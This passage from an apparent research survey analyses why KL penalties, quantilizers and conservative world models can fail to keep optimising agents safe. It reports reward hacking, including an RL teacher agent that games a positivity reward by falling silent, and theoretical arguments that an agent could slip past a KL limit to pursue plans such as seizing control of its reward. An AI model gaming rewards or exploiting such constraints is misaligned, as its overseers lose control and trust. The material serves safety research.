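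Staying near the data did badly here partly because the recorded policy was hardly better than random. Penalising the uncertainty of a single model did not help either, probably because a generative model can be confident where it has no data. CURE reweights the training data towards rare actions, generates more videos for close decisions and collects new recordings where coverage is missing. When only 0.5 per cent of the recordings were varied, adding 300 new ones cut regret from 0.69 to 0.44 without any other change. On the simulated pushing task, collecting the missing actions led to lower regret (0.30) than collecting the actions the model was most uncertain about (0.38). In all these tasks the planner chooses a single action per scene, so the results do not show how errors build up over a long plan.

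Staying near the data is the remedy with the clearest theory. Delgrange and colleagues limit how much more often a new policy may take any action than the recorded policy did. If that ratio is at most D at every step, a sequence of t actions can become at most D^t times as likely. With a discount of γ per step, the total effect stays finite only if γD is below 1. Their limit on the difference between real and predicted return accordingly contains the factor

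D/(1 − γD)

With γ = 0.99, the new policy may make any action at most 1 per cent more likely. The factor is 100 for an unchanged policy and 199 when D is 1.005. A developer could still change a policy a lot by making many small updates and collecting new data after each.

The practical algorithm only discourages larger changes, and on 57 Atari games it matched or beat two comparable methods. But a variant that trained its policy on the model's rollouts had a lower median score than those methods, so the evidence for planning inside the model is weak.

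Developers can also use an optimiser to find errors before a planner does. *PROWL* (Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) rewards an adversary playing Minecraft when the world model mispredicts what happens, then trains the model on those episodes. A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to a policy that imitates human players. On three unfamiliar tasks, the error in predicted motion was 4 per cent lower than after equal training on the imitating policy's own episodes, and 7 per cent lower on the hardest tenth of clips.

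With a weak penalty, the adversary mostly swung the camera wildly, which caused large errors but taught the model little about the game. Güzel and colleagues ran each setting only once and measured predictions, not a planner's decisions, so the modest gains may not make planning safer.

### A small KL from an imitation

For a similar reason, language-model developers often penalise an agent for moving away from a base policy. The reward is imperfect, so an agent that pursues it too hard may do something its designers never wanted. But the base policy is usually a learned imitation of people, with errors of its own. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what the penalty guarantees when the base policy has such errors.

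The argument involves three policies. The trusted policy is that of people who behave safely, the base policy is a model trained to imitate them, and the agent is trained for reward with a penalty for diverging from the base policy. Imitation makes KL(trusted‖base) small, and the penalty makes KL(agent‖base) small. Safety depends on KL(agent‖trusted), which can still be infinite when the other two are small.

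Their proof needs only two outcomes, a harmful act and a harmless one. For any ε up to 1, let the trusted policy never do the harmful act, and let the base and the agent both do it with probability ε/2. Then:

- KL(trusted‖base) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is below ε;
- KL(agent‖base) = 0, because the two policies are identical;
- KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite, because the agent does something that the trusted policy never does.

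With ε = 0.01, the base does harm 0.5 per cent of the time. An agent allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats from the base can raise this to 1.8 per cent. An agent that always does something to which the base gives probability b has a KL divergence of −ln b from the base. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something that the base would do once in 22,000 times, and a limit of 20 nats lets it always do something that the base would do once in 485 million times.

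### Unprecedented situations

An imitator could avoid this problem if it learned to give harmful acts almost no probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator doesn't give them such low probability in new situations. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest program. It then updates the weights using observations of what people did.

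The argument has four steps:

1. Choose an event that has never happened and is simple to describe, such as the calendar reaching a certain year.
2. For each hypothesis about people, construct a copy that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The copy needs only Δ extra bits, to describe the event, the reward function, one number that the calculation requires and a search for the plan.
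3. The copy therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both made identical predictions about all the data so far, so learning cannot change that ratio.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator gives the high-reward plan a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ). The agent can follow that plan at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL, or 0.69·Δ nats.

If Δ is 100 bits, the agent needs about 69 nats over its whole lifetime. A penalty that allowed 0.01 nats per token would allow that much within 7,000 tokens. This total does not depend on how long the plan lasts or how safely people behaved in the training data. This matters because Cohen and colleagues assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because a capable agent could get such reward only by taking control of how people reward it.

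More training data helps only because it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that has not yet occurred is more complex. That complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL budget hardly rises.

### A teacher that falls silent

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The base policy was also Mixtral. The researchers capped the agent's KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of using the usual penalty.

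With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies earned 0.5 each because they counted as neutral. The agent also switched to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the teacher had been silent a few times, Mixtral itself gave more silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the agent did the same with less success. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

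In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Developers should therefore track the total KL of a conversation, since the average per token can be small even when a change of behaviour at the start uses a lot of KL.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. They infer that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the data, although it is at most 10 nats from the base. This is plausible but depends on how consistently the agent is silent. If it fell silent in only half its conversations, the one-in-22,000 figure would imply only that it is at least 4.3 nats from the data.

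### How far the theorem applies to trained networks

No computer can run the imitator in the theorem, and a trained network does not hold an explicit list of hypotheses. But some parts of the argument still apply to trained networks. Networks give too much probability to things that never occur, as the damaged sentences in the artificial-language experiment showed, and an agent can seek out behaviour that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. The Mixtral experiment shows that once a strange behaviour has begun, a network can give a high probability to its continuing.

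The experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal plans are simple enough to incur only a small KL penalty. Silence is a simple pattern, whereas seizing control of a reward system would take many different steps. In the theorem, the imitator contains a program that computes those steps. A real network would have to predict the rest of the plan from its beginning, or the agent would incur a further KL penalty at almost every step. Whether current networks do this is an open question. A stronger base model might rule out more behaviour that people never show, but it might also be better at continuing a harmful plan. It seems reasonable to treat the theorem as a reason not to rely on a KL penalty alone, but not as a prediction that every such agent will get around the penalty.

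### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that errs in the safe direction. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives braking, swerving and accelerating probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0, and another gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06. The base policy then uses 0.90, 0.02 and 0. These add up to 0.92, so with the remaining probability of 0.08 it asks a person for help.

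If the trusted policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. KL(agent‖trusted) is then at most KL(agent‖imitator), so the penalty works at least as well as if the developers had the trusted policy itself. The imitator deliberately drops modes and rules things out. For an actor, this kind of error is harmless as long as asking for help is safe.

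The imitator asks less often over time, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, but it may still ask many times. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

The larger difficulty is building the set. To keep the true policy in it with probability 1 − δ, the threshold for including a hypothesis must be below δ times the true policy's starting weight. A program that describes human behaviour would be very long, so its starting weight would be tiny and the set would be enormous. An ensemble of networks could replace the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a plausible hypothesis.

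### Total variation and quantilizers

Another option is to measure the agent's distance from the base differently. Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation is a poor choice even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. Under total variation, moving 1 per cent of the probability adds the same distance wherever it goes, so the agent moves all of it to whatever earns the most reward. If maximum reward means catastrophe, a limit of 0.01 allows a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time. A finite KL limit rules out anything the base never does, but its advantage is smaller for acts that are merely rare. If the base causes a catastrophe once in a billion times, a KL limit of 0.01 nats still allows one 0.08 per cent of the time.

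Limiting the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's gives much better protection. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction f, in proportion to their base probabilities. With f = 0.01, for example, it picks from the top 1 per cent. Every action in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely as before, and all others get zero probability. So if c(a) is the harm done by action a, and is never negative,

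expected harm = Σ agent(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/f)·Σ base(a)·c(a)

If the base causes a catastrophe one time in a billion, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 causes one at most one time in 100 million. Its KL divergence from the base is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. An agent limited only to that much KL divergence could cause the catastrophe 13 per cent of the time.

MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit on expected harm, and *when to use quantilization* describes the result as the best lower bound on true value. This is because the unknown harm might be concentrated on whichever action's probability the agent has raised by the largest factor over the base distribution, and the only protection is to limit that factor. If the limit is 1/f, the most useful policy puts all its probability on the top fraction f of the base distribution.

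### Quantilizers with a learned base

If the base is a learned imitation, the guarantee needs another factor. Suppose it gives each harmful act at most r times the probability that the trusted policy gives it. Then

agent(a) ≤ base(a)/f ≤ (r/f)·trusted(a)

and the expected harm is at most r/f times that of the trusted policy. With f = 0.01 and r = 1,000, a catastrophe that people cause once in a billion times could happen once in 10,000.

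If the imitation invents harmful acts that people never do, r is infinite. The probability of harm is then at most ε/f, where ε is the probability of the invented acts. If ε is 0.001 and f is 0.01, the quantilizer could do harm 10 per cent of the time. If ε is as large as f and the flawed utility function ranks the invented acts highest, the quantilizer takes only those acts. A small f is therefore dangerous when smoothing errors have added such acts to the base.

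Dropped modes mainly make the quantilizer less useful. If the imitation omits a tenth of all behaviour and spreads its probability proportionally over the rest, r is only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But if one human plan in 200 would solve the task and the imitation has dropped those plans, the quantilizer can only choose among plans that fail. Dropped modes can also be dangerous if they leave mostly harmful acts in a particular situation, as with the imitator that never brakes for a child.

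Probability ratios multiply over steps, as they do in a rollout, so a quantilizer that applies f = 0.1 separately to each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Applying f once to whole plans limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the base distribution's own errors still multiply over the steps.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests building a quantilizer by drawing many outputs from a generative model and keeping the best. With n outputs, the chosen one is at most n times as likely to be harmful as a single output, so n plays the role of 1/f. The essay concludes that this gives little advantage over the model itself, since the quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, and sampling takes a lot of compute. One commenter replied that the quantilizer should be compared with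 a system that maximises utility outright, which seems fair.

Another commenter said that the guarantee requires a limit on each action's hidden cost. The inequality needs only a finite average cost under the base, but developers can't measure that average if it depends on disasters too rare to appear in samples.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The agents above exploit a faulty base. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can also fail when the base is perfectly known and only the reward is wrong. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If U has a heavy tail under the base policy (one that falls off more slowly than any exponential), an agent can achieve any average measured reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero.

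To do this, the agent raises the probability of a reward above some very high threshold t to c/t, and otherwise behaves like the base. These outputs add at least c to the average reward, because each earns more than t. The KL is roughly

(c/t)·ln(c/(t·P(U > t)))

where P(U > t) is the probability under the base. Suppose this probability is 1/t², and c is 10. Then the KL is about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000, although the extreme outputs add 20 to the average reward in both cases. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the KL would stay close to 10 nats.

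If the true utility has a light tail, its average approaches the base policy's level as the KL shrinks, even though the agent earns an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic, but a policy as good as the base need not be harmful. Harm is possible if the losses have a heavy tail, because the same construction can then make the average loss arbitrarily large.

A KL penalty does suffice if the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails. The factor exp(reward/β) that the optimal policy applies to the base, with β again the strength of the penalty, then splits in two:

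e^(U/β) = e^(X/β)·e^(V/β)

Independence means the second factor acts only on V. If the tails are light enough for an optimum to exist, weakening the penalty therefore favours ever higher utility. If utility has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Even when errors have light tails, true utility can stop rising with reward if the error depends on the utility. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Selecting for very high reward then picks outputs with large errors, and their average utility levels off at about 1, however high the reward. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and utility also explains why other experiments have found that too much optimisation lowers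 true utility. Outputs with large errors may tend to have features that people dislike.

Quantilizers, which select outputs above a reward threshold, have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of outputs above the threshold approaches the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. Lowering f then weakens the safety guarantee and eventually brings no gain in average utility over the base distribution.

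They also looked at two open reward models. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none that would make the exploit worthwhile. Using the best one 1 per cent of the time would use 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring for those models, but 16,000 samples provide little evidence about outputs with a base probability of one in 485 million, which a budget of 20 nats can make common.

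Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed exploit by capping the reward for each output. Capping only a function of the average reward does not work, because the agent can still reach that cap through a few extreme outputs. A per-output cap can distort the task, as when a trading agent stops distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones. It also does not correct a faulty base model. In the Mixtral experiment, the reward never exceeded 1, and the teacher still fell silent.
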